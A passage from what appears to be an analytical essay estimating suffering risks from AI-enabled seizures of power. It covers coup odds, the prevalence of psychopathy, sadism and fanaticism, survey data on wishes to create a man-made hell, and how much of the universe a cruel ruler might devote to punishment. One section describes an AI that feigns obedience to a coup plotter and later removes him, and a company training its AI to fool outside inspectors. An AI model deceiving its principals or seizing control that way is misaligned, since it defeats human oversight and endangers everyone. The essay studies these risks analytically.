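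These reasons have limits. A president with an obedient army can overthrow the constitution even when China is only weeks behind in AI, so such a coup shows little about the size of the country's lead. It is also difficult for a country to grow richer than the rest of the world combined. Hadshar notes that it would have to start with more than half of world GDP, give up some of the gains from trade and stop its technology from leaking. Today no country has much more than a quarter of world GDP. Space might offer a shortcut if the first country to reach distant resources could defend them, but nobody knows whether it could.

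Control over part of the world also counts. Two dictators might divide the world, or one might rule half of it beside a democracy. The formula can include these cases by counting each such ruler as a controller and limiting f, the fraction of all resources spent on suffering, to the ruler's share. If a ruler controlled a third of everything and spent 3% of that on punishment, f would be 1%. If an estimate has already reduced P(C | W) because the ruler lacks the whole world, reducing f for the same reason would count the limit twice.

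Coup forecasts leave out leaders who would not need a coup. Davidson considers the risk in China and Russia very large, since their rulers have already completed at least half of the steps and AI would only have to make their position permanent. If China came to lead in AI, its leader could control the world's most powerful systems without any event that forecasters would record as a seizure of power. P(C | W) has to include this case in addition to the figures above. Davidson thinks dictators in weaker countries matter much less for the long-term total, unless they can make a deal with a stronger power that protects their regime forever.

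### If the AI does not obey

A coup plotter who uses AI relies on it to obey, and nobody knows whether developers can ensure that. Forethought argues that people may attempt coups whether or not developers can. A plotter who could see that an AI had its own aims would probably not trust it with an army. But the AI might only appear obedient, in which case the coup could succeed and the AI could later remove the new ruler. Such a case counts as an AI takeover in this estimate, because the ruler's wishes do not decide how most resources are used.

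Lasting human control and AI takeover therefore exclude each other, at least where one power ends up with everything. The AI Futures Project's range of 2% to 20% applies only to futures without an AI takeover, so it has to be multiplied by the chance that no AI takeover happens. If the chance of AI takeover is 10%, which is roughly Davidson's estimate, the range becomes 1.8% to 18%. If it is 50%, the range becomes 1% to 10%. Adding the published figures for human and AI takeover without this correction would count some futures twice.

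The risk that an AI will disobey might also deter plotters. An AI that is loyally helping an executive seize power looks the same from outside as one that is using him and will turn on him later. Daniel Filan, host of the AXRP podcast, argued to Davidson that the head of an AI company already has a comfortable life and would risk a great deal by accepting even a 5% chance of handing the world to a hostile AI.

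Davidson was only partly convinced. A company might train its AI to fool less sophisticated outside inspectors and still be able to trust its own tests, if the AI had never learned to pass them. Many people also expect companies to release their systems widely despite some risk of misalignment, and a company that had already accepted that risk might not think a hidden loyalty added much to it. Filan replied that a plotter would have to push the AI into armies and governments faster than was prudent, and Davidson agreed that this gives some hope. The risk of misalignment probably makes a coup less likely, but mostly by deterring people who take that risk seriously.

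The overlap has also led to disagreement about whether preventing coups is worth the effort. Advocates had argued that it is, even if human takeover would be only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, because so few people work on preventing coups. Critics answered that a human takeover might end the race to build AI and so remove much of the danger of AI takeover. On those assumptions, anyone who thinks AI takeover is more than 10% likely could expect a coup to do more good than harm.

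The advocates replied that a successful coup suggests developers had managed to make the AI obey, because it was able to seize a country and then gave power to the person who had asked for it. They argued that in most such futures AI would probably not have taken over anyway, so the coup mainly replaced a future in which nobody took over.

Whether preventing coups does more good than harm depends partly on how often AI takeover would happen instead. Suppose that in 100 futures a coup would succeed and the ruler would stay in charge, and that the loss is 1 from an AI takeover and 0.1 from a human takeover. Preventing all 100 coups avoids a loss of 10. If AI takeover would then happen in 30 of those futures, prevention does more harm than good, but if it would happen in only 5, prevention is worthwhile. The unconditional chance of AI takeover should not be used here, because futures in which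 an AI would have obeyed a plotter are not typical. These losses also measure the future's lost value, not the resulting suffering. If human takeover causes more suffering than AI takeover, preventing the coups reduces suffering in both cases.

The critics answered that a coup in one country would not end the race between countries. The advocates conceded this for a close race, but thought a coup might end the race if that country was far ahead. The critics also argued that a misaligned AI might find a human ruler useful for a long time, for example in dealing with foreign governments. It might carry out the ruler's orders for years before it stopped obeying, so its obedience just after the coup would prove little.

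## How likely the controller is to be malevolent or fanatical

Someone who seizes control through AI is unlikely to be a typical person, so the share of malevolent people in the population is only a starting point for judging the controller. The *selection ratio*, r, is how many times likelier a harmful type of person is to end up in control than anyone else. If p is that type's share of the population, the chance that the controller belongs to it is

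pr / (pr + 1 − p)

Suppose that 10 people in a town of 1,000 are malevolent and that r is 20. Give each ordinary person one ticket in a draw for control and each malevolent person 20. The malevolent people hold 200 of the 1,190 tickets, so the chance that one of them wins is about 17%. With r = 5 they hold 50 of 1,040 tickets, or about 5%. With r = 100 they hold 1,000 of 1,990, or about 50%. Other starting points give these results:

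| Prevalence (p) | r = 5 | r = 20 | r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 9% |
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 50% |
| 5% | 21% | 51% | 84% |
| 10% | 36% | 69% | 92% |

When the result is small, it is close to p × r, so a tenfold error in the prevalence (p) changes it as much as a tenfold error in the selection ratio (r). Both numbers must also be based on the same definition and the same starting population. A prevalence measured among politicians already includes some selection for power, so multiplying it by a ratio that compares rulers with the general public would count that selection twice.

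### How common the dark traits are

Psychopathy has the best prevalence data of the dark traits, but even its estimates depend heavily on the test used. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 15 studies with a total of 11,497 adults in Western countries and estimated a prevalence of 4.5%, although individual samples ranged from 0% to 21%. The estimate was 1.2% in studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) or a version of it, and 5.4% in studies that used other instruments, mostly self-report questionnaires.

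A PCL-R assessor interviews the person, checks the answers against files and scores 20 items from 0 to 2. The usual cut-off for psychopathy is 30 of the 40 points. The psychologist Robert Hare developed the checklist by studying prisoners, and some items concern juvenile delinquency or breaches of parole, so a ruthless executive with a clean record will score low on those.

For many of the questionnaires, the cut-off partly determines in advance what percentage of people will be counted. Several studies counted anyone who scored more than two standard deviations above the average (the standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). If scores follow a bell curve, about 2% of people pass that mark, however kind or cruel the average person is. A study of Australian purchasing staff used one and a half standard deviations, which about 7% would pass. These percentages measure how many people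 are unusually callous for their society, not how many would order torture.

Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, tried to avoid the disagreement between tests by translating the main models of psychopathy into the terms of one general personality questionnaire. They mostly required people to stand out from the average on at least 75% of the relevant traits. About 0.55% of the 682 adults (roughly four people) did so, and about 1.65% (roughly eleven) met a looser standard of 60%. The figures are imprecise because these counts are small and psychology students recruited the sample from among friends and relatives, but they still suggest that 4.5% is too high for the severe form.

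Psychopathy also doesn't quite match the trait that matters here. Althaus and Baumann note that the PCL-R combines cruelty, manipulation and lack of guilt with impulsiveness, angry outbursts and a lack of realistic goals. They think someone with the first group of features but not the second is probably more dangerous than someone with both. An impulsive person is less likely to carry out a plan that takes years.

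The estimated rate of narcissism depends heavily on the cut-off. In a survey of 43,093 American adults, 6.2% had at least five of the nine symptoms of narcissistic personality disorder, at least one of which caused problems in their work or social life. When researchers counted only symptoms that caused distress or impairment, the rate fell to 1.0%. The stricter rule makes sense for doctors, but this estimate should include narcissists who function well, because they are better placed to reach power.

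Sadism is the trait that matters most for deliberately inflicted suffering, and it has the weakest data. Non-sexual sadism has never been a full psychiatric diagnosis, so it has no standard cut-off. *Sadism and Personality Disorders* (Lobbestael, Slaoui and Gollwitzer, 2023) reports that about 7% of students admit to everyday sadism, meaning enjoyment of cruelty in mild or socially accepted forms. The figure comes from a 2004 conference paper on Irish students. Questionnaires measure the trait with statements such as "I enjoy seeing people hurt".

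Some researchers have tested behaviour instead, by letting people grind up insects (the killing is simulated) or blast an opponent with noise. In research covered by PsyPost's *New psychology study shows how a dark trait predicts a disturbing kind of pleasure*, 11% of the mostly student participants reported more pleasure after grinding insects, and 20% did after blasting noise. Lobbestael and colleagues warn that people who score high on sadism scales do not always behave sadistically. Enjoying a noise blast in a laboratory is also weak evidence that someone wants to torture millions of people.

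In a much larger survey, over 37,000 people from more than 30 countries responded to a more direct statement about wanting to hurt people. Almost 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. Some of them may have had one hated person in mind, and others may have been joking. The statement comes from a questionnaire that scores people from 1 to 5 on the Dark Factor, the common core of the dark traits. Among more than two million people who took such questionnaires online, about 3% averaged 4 or higher. Someone who agreed with every dark statement and disagreed with every kind one would score at least 4.

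In *Beyond good and evil*, Skvarc, Patafio and colleagues (2026) used a statistical method, rather than a fixed cut-off, to sort 2,332 Australian adults into groups with similar patterns of traits. They labelled 8.7% malevolent, 20.7% benevolent and the rest balanced. In *Reimagining malevolence* (2024), Diao favours this approach because the cut-offs are less arbitrary and moderate levels of several traits can together count as malevolence. But the method sorts people relative to others in the sample. The malevolent group reported more sadism and more hurtful behaviour, such as spreading rumours, but few of its members would come close to meeting this estimate's definition of a malevolent actor.

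Adding the figures for psychopathy, narcissism and sadism would count many people more than once. In *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature* (2017), Muris and colleagues pooled earlier studies and found substantial correlations among narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Lobbestael and colleagues report a correlation of 0.58 between psychopathy and sadism. A reasonable middle estimate for the share of people with strongly elevated dark traits is 1%, and anything from 0.5% to 5% is defensible.

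### How many people are fanatics

Althaus and several co-authors put the number of ideological fanatics at 500 million to 1 billion, or about 6–12% of humanity. They used support for ideological violence as the main sign of fanaticism, on the grounds that people who endorse it usually also feel certain and hate the targets. They then estimated four groups separately:

| Movement | Estimated fanatics | Main basis |
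|---|---|---|
| Radical Islam | about 400 million | A 2013 survey of 39 countries, in which the equivalent of 350 million Muslims supported the death penalty for leaving Islam |
| Christian fundamentalism | 200–250 million | Surveys in the United States and 19 African countries |
| Extreme ethno-nationalism | 50–400 million | Very little usable data |
| Radical communism | 5–50 million | A guess that 5–25% of the Chinese Communist Party's 100 million members are true believers |

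These add up to between 655 million and 1.1 billion, a range the team lowered because some people belong to more than one group.

The total depends heavily on the cut-off. Only about 150 million Muslims said that suicide bombing in defence of Islam was sometimes or often justified, less than half the number who supported death for leaving the faith. In a poll from 2001 to 2007, 7% of Muslims called the September 11 attacks completely justified, and about 37% called them completely or partly justified. The evidence on American Christians includes the finding that 20% of adults agree that God has called Christians to "exercise dominion" over American society, but that statement doesn't mention violence.

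Survey answers may also be bravado, or may hide views people are ashamed of. If only one in ten of the people counted in the estimate would support mass violence once it began, the prevalence would be 0.6–1.2%, about the same as for malevolence.

Fanatics are much rarer among governments. The same team describes Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies. Together they have about 2% of the world's population and 0.5% of its economic output. If each state's rulers had a chance of controlling transformative AI equal to the state's share of world output, fanatics would make up only 0.5% of controllers, compared with 6–12% of people. That implies a selection ratio of about 0.04 to 0.08, so a fanatic would be at least 12 times less likely than a non-fanatic to gain control.

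This ratio is too low as a forecast because it leaves out fanatics who might rise inside a leading AI power, and today's governments may not be in office when the most powerful AI arrives. At their peak, communist governments ruled more than a third of humanity, though not all of them were fanatical by a strict definition. The Nazi party was founded less than 25 years before the Holocaust. Very fast technological change could also produce the kind of disorder in which such movements grow.

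### Wanting power, seizing it and keeping it

The selection ratio, r, is the product of three ratios: how much more likely a harmful type of person is than other people to want absolute power, to try to seize it if they want it, and to succeed if they try. With invented values of 4, 3 and 0.5, r is 6. The last value is below 1 because harmful people may be worse at seizing power, even if they are more likely to want it.

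People who score high on the dark traits report a stronger desire for power, most clearly for narcissism and psychopathy. Fanatics want power because their cause requires total victory. But other people can also seek absolute power, out of ordinary ambition or fear that a rival will get it first.

The need to use force to take power ought to favour harmful people more strongly. Lenin and Mao took power by violence, and Hitler attempted a coup before turning to elections. AI could weaken this effect by making a coup possible with little bloodshed. An official who would never order troops to fire on a crowd might still let an AI system quietly take over a ministry. Each such person who becomes a possible plotter lowers r. Althaus et al. accept that malevolent and fanatical people might be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt a coup.

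The evidence on ability is mixed. The impulsive side of psychopathy is associated with prison and homelessness, while the callous side is associated with charm and skill at manipulation. In a study of corporate managers, those with psychopathic traits communicated well and sometimes impressed their superiors, but managed people poorly and were rated badly by their subordinates. Being disliked by subordinates would matter less to a plotter whose soldiers and staff were machines. A plot that had to stay secret for years would favour patient, self-controlled people, including the malevolent ones whom Althaus and Baumann consider most dangerous.

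Fanatics have handicaps of their own. Their dogmas lead to bad decisions, as when Islamic State wasted fighters on the unimportant town of Dabiq because a prophecy named it as the site of a final battle. They find it hard to keep allies because they see most outsiders as enemies. Their science also suffers. Nazi Germany drove out many of its best physicists, and its nuclear programme failed partly because the regime rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics".

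These weaknesses are real but may take effect too slowly to keep a fanatic from controlling transformative AI. Nazi Germany still built the V-2 rocket, and the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons, because both allowed clear thinking in the fields that brought military power. A fanatical state might also steal an AI system it could not have developed. And a fanatic who rose to the top of a leading AI company or a technologically advanced country could rely on the work of people who didn't share the ideology.

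The most capable AI comes from a few companies, most of them American, with Chinese developers trailing them. This keeps the three fanatical states far from the lead. It also means that the people with a realistic chance of seizing control may be few enough to name. Suppose there are 20 of them, and two are malevolent and each five times as likely to seize control as any of the others. Putting p = 10% and r = 5 into the formula gives a 36% chance that the controller is malevolent. If none of the 20 is malevolent, the chance is zero, however common malevolence is elsewhere. With so few candidates, the true figure depends on a few individuals, and surveys of the public provide little information about them.

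### What evidence about leaders can show

In the meta-analysis by Sanz-García and colleagues, 12.9% of people in samples from companies and other organisations met the cut-off for psychopathy, against 1.9% in community samples. Taken at face value, this gives a selection ratio of nearly 8. But the 12.9% figure comes from only three studies with 668 people, with a margin of error from 3% to 25%. Some of these people were not leaders, as almost half of the advertising staff in one study held low-level jobs. Among university students, 8.1% met the cut-off, even though getting into university does not require much ruthlessness, so differences in cut-offs may explain part of the gap between the organisational and community samples.

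Maier and colleagues gave a short Dark Factor questionnaire to candidates for German state parliaments. The candidates scored about 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students had, on a scale from 1 to 5. Such a gap in averages can mean a much larger difference at the extreme. Suppose, for illustration, that the gap equals one standard deviation on a bell curve. About 9% of candidates would then pass a cut-off that 1% of students pass, which makes r about 10. At a cut-off that 0.1% of students pass, about 1.8% of candidates would pass, and r would be about 19. A narrower definition of malevolence therefore lowers p but raises r, and combining values of p and r from different definitions gives a meaningless result.

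Neither comparison includes anyone who seized a country illegally, and doing that probably selects much more strongly for dark traits than running for a state parliament does. For AI-enabled coups in democracies, an r of 5 to 20 is a reasonable guess for malevolence, with the lower end more likely if the technology makes coups easy and bloodless. For rulers who have already fought their way to the top of a violent dictatorship, r could be far higher. At r = 1,000, a prevalence of 1% gives a 91% chance that the ruler is malevolent, and the exact prevalence hardly matters.

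Lists of famous tyrants can't show how common malevolence is among rulers, because people choose the names by the harm those rulers did. Suppose 10 of 100 rulers are malevolent, and five of those 10 and five of the other 90 commit mass atrocities. Someone who studies only the ten who committed atrocities will find that half are malevolent, although the share among all 100 rulers is 10%.

Hindsight makes the error larger, because historians may look for dark traits mainly in leaders who did great harm. They can read the same coldness as cruelty in a leader who started a famine and as steadiness in one who won a just war. If five of the ten worst rulers were malevolent and historians wrongly called two of the other five malevolent, the share would appear to be 70% instead of 50%.

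The opposite bias affects living people, whose malevolence can go undetected. Those with a formal diagnosis have usually sought help or committed a crime, while a malevolent person with good self-control has no reason to see a therapist and may never face a court. Such a person can also lie on a questionnaire, and many dictators successfully presented themselves as selfless servants of the people. Colleagues are not reliable judges either. In a study of 91 leaders in Germany and Hungary, leaders' ratings of their own psychopathy correlated at only 0.26 with their subordinates' ratings of them.

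There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out. The first raises estimates of r that rely on notorious rulers. The second lowers estimates of p, and also estimates of r if the people who hide their character best are most likely to reach the top. The second bias also makes a clean record poor evidence that a particular candidate for power is safe.

### Malevolent fanatics

The overlap between malevolence and fanaticism is not confined to leaders. Althaus and Baumann cite several studies that link the dark traits to political extremism, including support for violence in pursuit of political aims. To avoid counting a malevolent fanatic twice, one can divide harmful people into three groups that do not overlap and give each its own selection ratio. In the terms of the earlier draw, each group's tickets are its share of the population multiplied by its ratio. The shares and ratios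 here are invented:

| Group | Share of population | r | Tickets | Chance of being the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malevolent only | 0.8% | 10 | 8.0 | 6.7% |
| Fanatical only | 4.8% | 2 | 9.6 | 8.0% |
| Both | 0.2% | 40 | 8.0 | 6.7% |
| Neither | 94.2% | 1 | 94.2 | 78.6% |

In this example, the chance that the controller is malevolent or fanatical is 21.4%. Counting malevolent fanatics twice would give 28%. Malevolent fanatics make up one in 500 people but one in 15 controllers, because they combine a stronger wish for power with a cause that attracts followers. Halving all three ratios for the harmful groups lowers the overall chance to 12%, and doubling them raises it to 35%.

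## What such a controller would do

A cruel ruler whose power was secure might keep a few old enemies in agony forever, build prisons across thousands of galaxies, or lose interest in cruelty. The formula covers these possibilities with two factors. P(S | H, C, W) is the chance that a malevolent or fanatical controller creates lasting deliberate suffering, and f is the fraction of all reachable resources that goes into it. Both depend on what counts as lasting suffering. The estimates below count even a single victim, which makes the chance fairly high and the typical fraction tiny. Counting only suffering on the scale of galaxies would make the chance much lower and the fraction much larger.

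No ruler has ever had this kind of power, so the nearest thing to direct data is what ordinary people say they would want.

### A survey on eternal punishment

Althaus and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults about extreme punishment that never ends. The participants came from one mostly Christian country (the United States), two mostly atheist or agnostic countries (Britain and China) and three mostly Muslim countries (Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia). The team analysed only the 1,084 people who passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly, gave a plausible age and did not badly contradict themselves. For example, someone who said that 80% of people deserve extremely happy lives and 60% deserve unbearable pain forever would fail the last test.

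Participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale:

- If hell did not exist, people should create it to punish everyone evil with extreme suffering forever.
- If they could create a system that made deserving people feel unbearable pain forever, they would.
- The world should have such a system.

To test whether respondents meant their answers, the team also asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, with 11 options from "Not at all" to "Forever", and what share of all people deserve unbearable pain forever. The team called a person's answers "consistent and concerning" if the person agreed with a statement (5 or higher), chose "Forever" and gave a share of at least 1%.

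| Statement | US, UK, Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| People should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| I would create the system | 7–11% | 16–23% |
| The world should have the system | 8–11% | 19–24% |

More than half the participants thought that at least 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, deserves unbearable pain forever. A quarter put the share at 7% or more. Anyone who acted on such answers would also choose an intensity, i, close to 1.

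Wanting to create hell correlated at 0.25 with sadism and at 0.26 to 0.37 with several items that measured fanaticism. The highest correlation was with the view that society should always uphold one's core principles, whether or not other people agree. These correlations are modest, but they matter more at the extremes. If 15% of the public wants to create hell and all the traits follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.25 implies that about 35% of the most sadistic 1% want it, and a correlation of 0.37 implies about the same for the most fanatical 10%. People in these groups would be roughly twice as likely as others to say they want to create hell, although most still would not.

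### How far to trust the answers

The team excluded about two thirds of the participants, and in Pakistan only 13% passed the checks, but the results changed little when the team put the excluded people back in. In a stricter sample of 748, the answers were similar and somewhat less punitive. Random clicking can't explain the results, because a person who clicked at random would agree with the hell statement about three times in seven and choose "Forever" one time in 11, and so would meet the rule only about 4% of the time.

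Respondents who hurried but didn't click at random are harder to rule out. Someone paid per survey might read every question as "Are evil people bad?" and choose the strongest answer each time. The Pakistani answers suggest that many people had no settled view, since 51% agreed that people should create hell, but only 25% also chose "Forever", and only 10.5% met all three conditions. Agreement with the hell statement alone was 51–57% in the four non-Western samples and 18–20% in the American and British ones. Translation and a belief that the threat of hell deters crime may each explain some of that gap.

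Online samples are also unrepresentative. Of the Americans recruited through one service, 39% were atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14% from another, much closer to the national figure.

American polls on religion make the survey's results less surprising. In Lifeway Research polling reported by the news site ChurchLeaders, 59% of Americans called hell a real place where certain people will be punished forever. A quarter thought even the smallest sin deserves eternal damnation, up from 18% in 2014. About 30% of adults under 50 held this view, compared with 18% of those aged 65 and over (Earls, 2021). But believing that God will punish sinners is different from wanting people to do it. Christianity and Islam both leave that judgement to God, and most believers would probably see a man-made hell as blasphemy.

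The largest doubt is whether people would do what they say in surveys. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a detailed fantasy of tormenting Hitler, but insists that he would never want to carry it out. Many people who agreed with a survey statement would presumably recoil from a real victim. Althaus and colleagues reply that powerful AI could make the act as quick and abstract as answering the survey, because the ruler would only have to say what he wanted. They point out that the airmen who bombed Hiroshima probably could not have killed its people by hand. However, a ruler who imposed eternal punishment would have endless opportunities to stop it.

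A factor of 1.5 to 2 is a reasonable discount for careless or exaggerated answers, given how well the results held up under different exclusion rules. The difference between what people say and what they would do justifies a much larger discount, perhaps a factor of 3 to 10, though no experiment has measured it. Together these reduce the 35% figure for highly sadistic or fanatical people to between 2% and 8%. That is probably too low for P(S | H, C, W), because people who have just seized a country have shown that they act on their wishes. A ruler who rejects the idea of a hell for all evil people might also still keep a few hated rivals in pain forever.

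### Whether cruelty outlasts the struggle for power

Much of the cruelty of past rulers helped them stay in power. Torture frightened opponents and produced information and confessions. A ruler with an obedient army of machines and total surveillance would need none of this. Forethought similarly argues that people with dark traits often treat others badly because they gain from it, and that a world leader with very advanced technology and no shortages would have less to gain.

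*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* explains most of what looks like evil in dictators by what they must do to keep power. Anyone who rules through a small group of supporters has to buy off cronies and crush rivals, whatever he would personally prefer. According to the essay, Putin probably loves adoration, but his admirers don't have to suffer for him to receive it.

This argument is strong for a controller who is manipulative and callous but not sadistic. It is weaker for a sadist, because security removes restraints on cruelty as well as motives for it. A secure controller would not have to worry, as earlier tyrants did, that excessive cruelty would provoke a revolt or disgust the guards. Althaus and colleagues also think that the torture in Nazi camps, the Gulag and the Khmer Rouge's prison at Tuol Sleng went beyond what deterrence or interrogation required. Hitler gained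 nothing politically from repeatedly watching the film of his enemies' hangings. A commenter on the Putin essay argued that terrorising people gives a pleasure that admiration does not, and that many people enjoy having an outgroup they are allowed to treat cruelly.

AI might satisfy such a ruler without real victims. Another commenter suggested that a sadist wants the feeling of power over others, which technology could supply directly. The essay's author replied that most people want more than a feeling. The essay offers a different hope, that a being designed only to cower convincingly might lack the capacity to suffer, just as the ideal cow for producing meat would be a mass of growing muscle and fat with no mind. Such a being would satisfy only a ruler who didn't care whether the pain was real.

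### How much cruelty would be enough

Even a ruler who never tires of cruelty may need very few resources for it. The Putin essay imagines a dictator who hates a man called Bob. The dictator could torture Bob and thousands of other enemies on Earth for eternity while the rest of the universe flourishes. To ruin the future as a whole, he would have to create new people to torture, such as trillions of copies of Bob, and the essay argues that very few people would want to do that.

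Even a ruler who wanted to condemn most of humanity would use only a tiny share of the resources within reach if he stopped with the people who already exist. A human body uses about 100 watts, so keeping all 8 billion people alive in torment would take 800 billion watts for their bodies, less than a hundred-trillionth of the Sun's output. If each of the 20 billion galaxies within reach has 100 billion stars, a ruler who used an entire solar system to punish his enemies would use about 5 × 10⁻²² of all resources.

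Whether he would stop depends partly on whether his aims are selfish or moral. Most egoists would probably be content with a galaxy or two, since they could never visit the rest. Moral aims often have no such limit. If a ruler believes that something is good in itself, he will think twice as much of it is better and see every unused galaxy as a missed opportunity. Althaus and colleagues fear that fanatics would maximise in this way, whereas most people compromise and settle for enough. A sadist who tortures for pleasure is therefore likely to have a much lower f than a fanatic who tortures on principle. He may also be easier to bargain with. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* notes that selfish people might reduce the suffering they cause in return for resources, while people who value suffering would be much harder to trade with.

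Retributivists want wrongdoers to suffer, but that alone gives them no reason to create more wrongdoers. A fanatic could punish existing heretics and use AI to prevent anyone from becoming one again.

The number of victims might still grow in several ways. Some Christian theologians taught that the saved in heaven will see the sufferings of the damned, and Thomas Aquinas thought the sight would add to their happiness. A ruler who took this literally might want a hell beside every paradise he built. In a purity spiral, members of a movement compete to prove their commitment, as happened during the French Revolution's Reign of Terror and Mao's Cultural Revolution. Anyone who proposes mere execution may look like a traitor, and the definition of an enemy keeps expanding. People can also be cruel as a joke. One commenter on the Putin essay compared a person who might make a trillion copies of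 Bob to people who post flashing images on epilepsy forums because they find it funny.

Eternal sentences also accumulate. Suppose people live for 100 years, every generation is the same size, and the regime condemns 1% of each to eternal punishment. After 100 generations, or 10,000 years, there would be as many prisoners as free people. If a prisoner used as many resources as a free person, and this happened everywhere the regime settled, f would reach one half. More than half of the survey's participants thought that at least 1% of people deserve such a sentence, but few of them can have considered how the number of prisoners would grow over generations.

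### Whether the ruler would soften

A ruler who lived for thousands of years would have time to change his mind. Optimists expect him to become kinder, because he would be safe from rivals and would have an honest adviser more capable than any human. People who feel secure and fulfilled seldom mistreat those in their power, and few could hold a grudge for centuries. One participant in a discussion of *Alignment to evil* hoped that a permanent dictator's concern for others would widen over time. The participant expected knowledge, not power, to bring this about, and was far from sure which kinds of people would never change.

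*Two sources of human misalignment* gives the opposing view of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky sees no reason to assume that a head of state with really bad values would become nice after gaining wealth, power or a digital body. The essay adds that people with malevolent traits differ in how they regard those traits. Some would get rid of their cruel urges if they could. Others endorse their urges and see empathy as weakness, so reflection might only make them more consistently cruel.

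Fanatics may be harder to change, because their ideology holds that doubt is evil. Althaus and colleagues imagine the leader of a theocracy who obtains superintelligent AI in 2040 after overseeing the torture and execution of thousands. If he learned the truth, he would see that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI that tried to give him what he most deeply wanted might spare him that knowledge and reshape the world to fit his beliefs instead. If his scriptures described a hell, the AI might build one. Althaus and colleagues know of no serious theologian who has advocated creating a hell with technology, and they expect the danger to come from confused or self-serving readings of scripture.

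The Putin essay doubts that such beliefs would survive. It argues that false beliefs harm the people who hold them, so almost anyone with an intact mind would want true ones about matters this important, and that people with badly broken minds rarely reach high office. In the comments, its author was more than 90% confident that Putin in particular would not fill the universe with victims.

The claim about high office fits history poorly. Hitler set out his racial dogmas in *Mein Kampf* almost a decade before he took office, and he, Lenin and Mao were all extremely good at gaining power. The assumption that people want the truth is also weaker than it seems. In the World Values Survey, about 30% of Americans said they would side with their religion if it conflicted with science, and over 90% of respondents in Pakistan agreed that religion is always right in such conflicts. Most of these people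 are not fanatics, but a fanatic is unlikely to care more about evidence than they do.

Some believers might also want hell to exist even after they stopped believing in God. A commenter on the Putin essay thought they may have come to see hell as part of what makes a world just. Another commenter pointed out that a ruler with godlike powers could keep the idea that a god may condemn people, as long as he accepted that he had become a god.

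Yudkowsky once suggested that terrorists wise enough to build an obedient superintelligence would also be humble enough to give it better aims than their own. This is not very reassuring if the terrorists can steal the system, or if their engineers don't share their beliefs.

### How long it would last

Duration can matter more than intent. Suppose one regime spends 10% of its resources on cruelty and falls after a century, while another spends 0.1% and lasts for a billion years. If both have the same resources each year, the milder regime causes 100,000 times as much suffering.

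Small chances of change add up over such periods. If a ruler has a 1% chance per century of relenting or losing power, his regime will last 10,000 years on average, and its chance of lasting a million years is practically zero. In 10,000 years even light crosses only about a tenth of the Milky Way, so f would be negligible. For f to be large, the yearly chance of change has to be almost exactly zero, which means lock-in. The exception is a ruler who sends out machines at nearly the speed of light with orders nobody can revoke, because even if he relented a century later, he would be unable to catch them.

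Buhler argues that malevolent controllers are more likely than others to seek lock-in. An altruistic controller would want to be able to correct mistakes and a careless one would not plan for permanence, but a malevolent one might make permanence a priority. Buhler's examples include the Nazis' "Thousand-Year Reich" and the pharaoh Akhenaten. Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten and promised, in the names he gave his monuments, that they would stand forever. After his death the old religion gradually returned, and Egyptians demolished many of the monuments.

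These examples don't establish the point. Akhenaten was promoting a religion, and nothing in the story shows that he was cruel. Many ordinary kings wanted their dynasties to rule forever, and a well-meaning president might want to make a good constitution permanent. Even a carelessly built AI would have a reason to protect its goals, since it could not achieve them if somebody changed them.

A controller can lock in his rule or his values. A selfish tyrant wants to stay alive and in power, but he gains little by fixing his own values, because that would restrict his freedom, so he could still soften. A fanatic who regards doubt as a sin has a motive to prevent his successors and his own future self from ever betraying the cause. Buhler's argument therefore seems stronger for fanatics than for people who are only malevolent. Total harm depends on how often harmful controllers achieve lock-in,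 not on whether they want it more than other rulers do.

The chance of lock-in should enter the estimate only once. The simplest choice is to include it in P(S | H, C, W), so that f describes only regimes that last.

With lock-in included, a range of 5% to 50% for P(S | H, C, W) seems defensible. The low end fits the discounted survey results and would be right if most cruelty fades or the ruler eventually relents. The high end would be right if most sadists and fanatics used secure power to do what they already want to do, and made it permanent. One optimistic writer expects rule by a single person with superintelligent AI to turn out well in 90–99% of cases, but still gives a 1–10% chance that the person would be cruel enough to cause horrors. If 20% of controllers are malevolent or fanatical and only they cause horrors, that estimate also implies that 5–50% of them would do so.

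### From one part in a million to one half

The possible values of f are much further apart, because they depend on whether the ruler's wish for suffering grows with his resources:

| What the ruler wants | Approximate f |
|---|---|
| Punishment of known enemies, in one solar system | 5 × 10⁻²² |
| A private galaxy in which to enjoy cruelty | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| A small place of punishment in every part of a mostly happy civilisation | 0.000001 |
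| Eternal punishment for some of every generation | up to 0.5 |

A ruler who devoted one millionth of his resources to causing suffering would be using 20,000 galaxies for it. He would want suffering to exist wherever his civilisation went, but would care far more about other things. A ruler who devoted half would believe that justice requires endless punishment, and would keep finding or creating people he thinks deserve it.

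The formula uses the average share of resources spent on punishment across all harmful controllers who create lasting suffering, and the rare controllers who spend the most dominate that average. If 1% of them spend half of all resources on punishment and the other 99% spend practically nothing, the average is 0.5%. For the average to be as low as one in a million, at most one in 500,000 could spend that much. Nobody can be that confident about the motives of rulers unlike any in history, unless there is a general reason why no one would create new victims. The best candidates for such a reason are the limits of selfish appetites and of retributivism, but both have exceptions. An average near one half would require nearly all of these rulers to want ever more victims, which neither sadism nor a belief in deserved punishment implies.

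## Deliberate cruelty compared with indifference

Controllers who want others to suffer are rare, and many of them would need few resources to get what they want. People and AI systems that are indifferent to suffering are probably much more common. If an indifferent agent ran the world's factories and computers for a billion years, it might cause more suffering as a side effect than sadists and fanatics would cause on purpose.

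### Agential, incidental and natural suffering

Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, divides suffering risks by how the suffering comes about:

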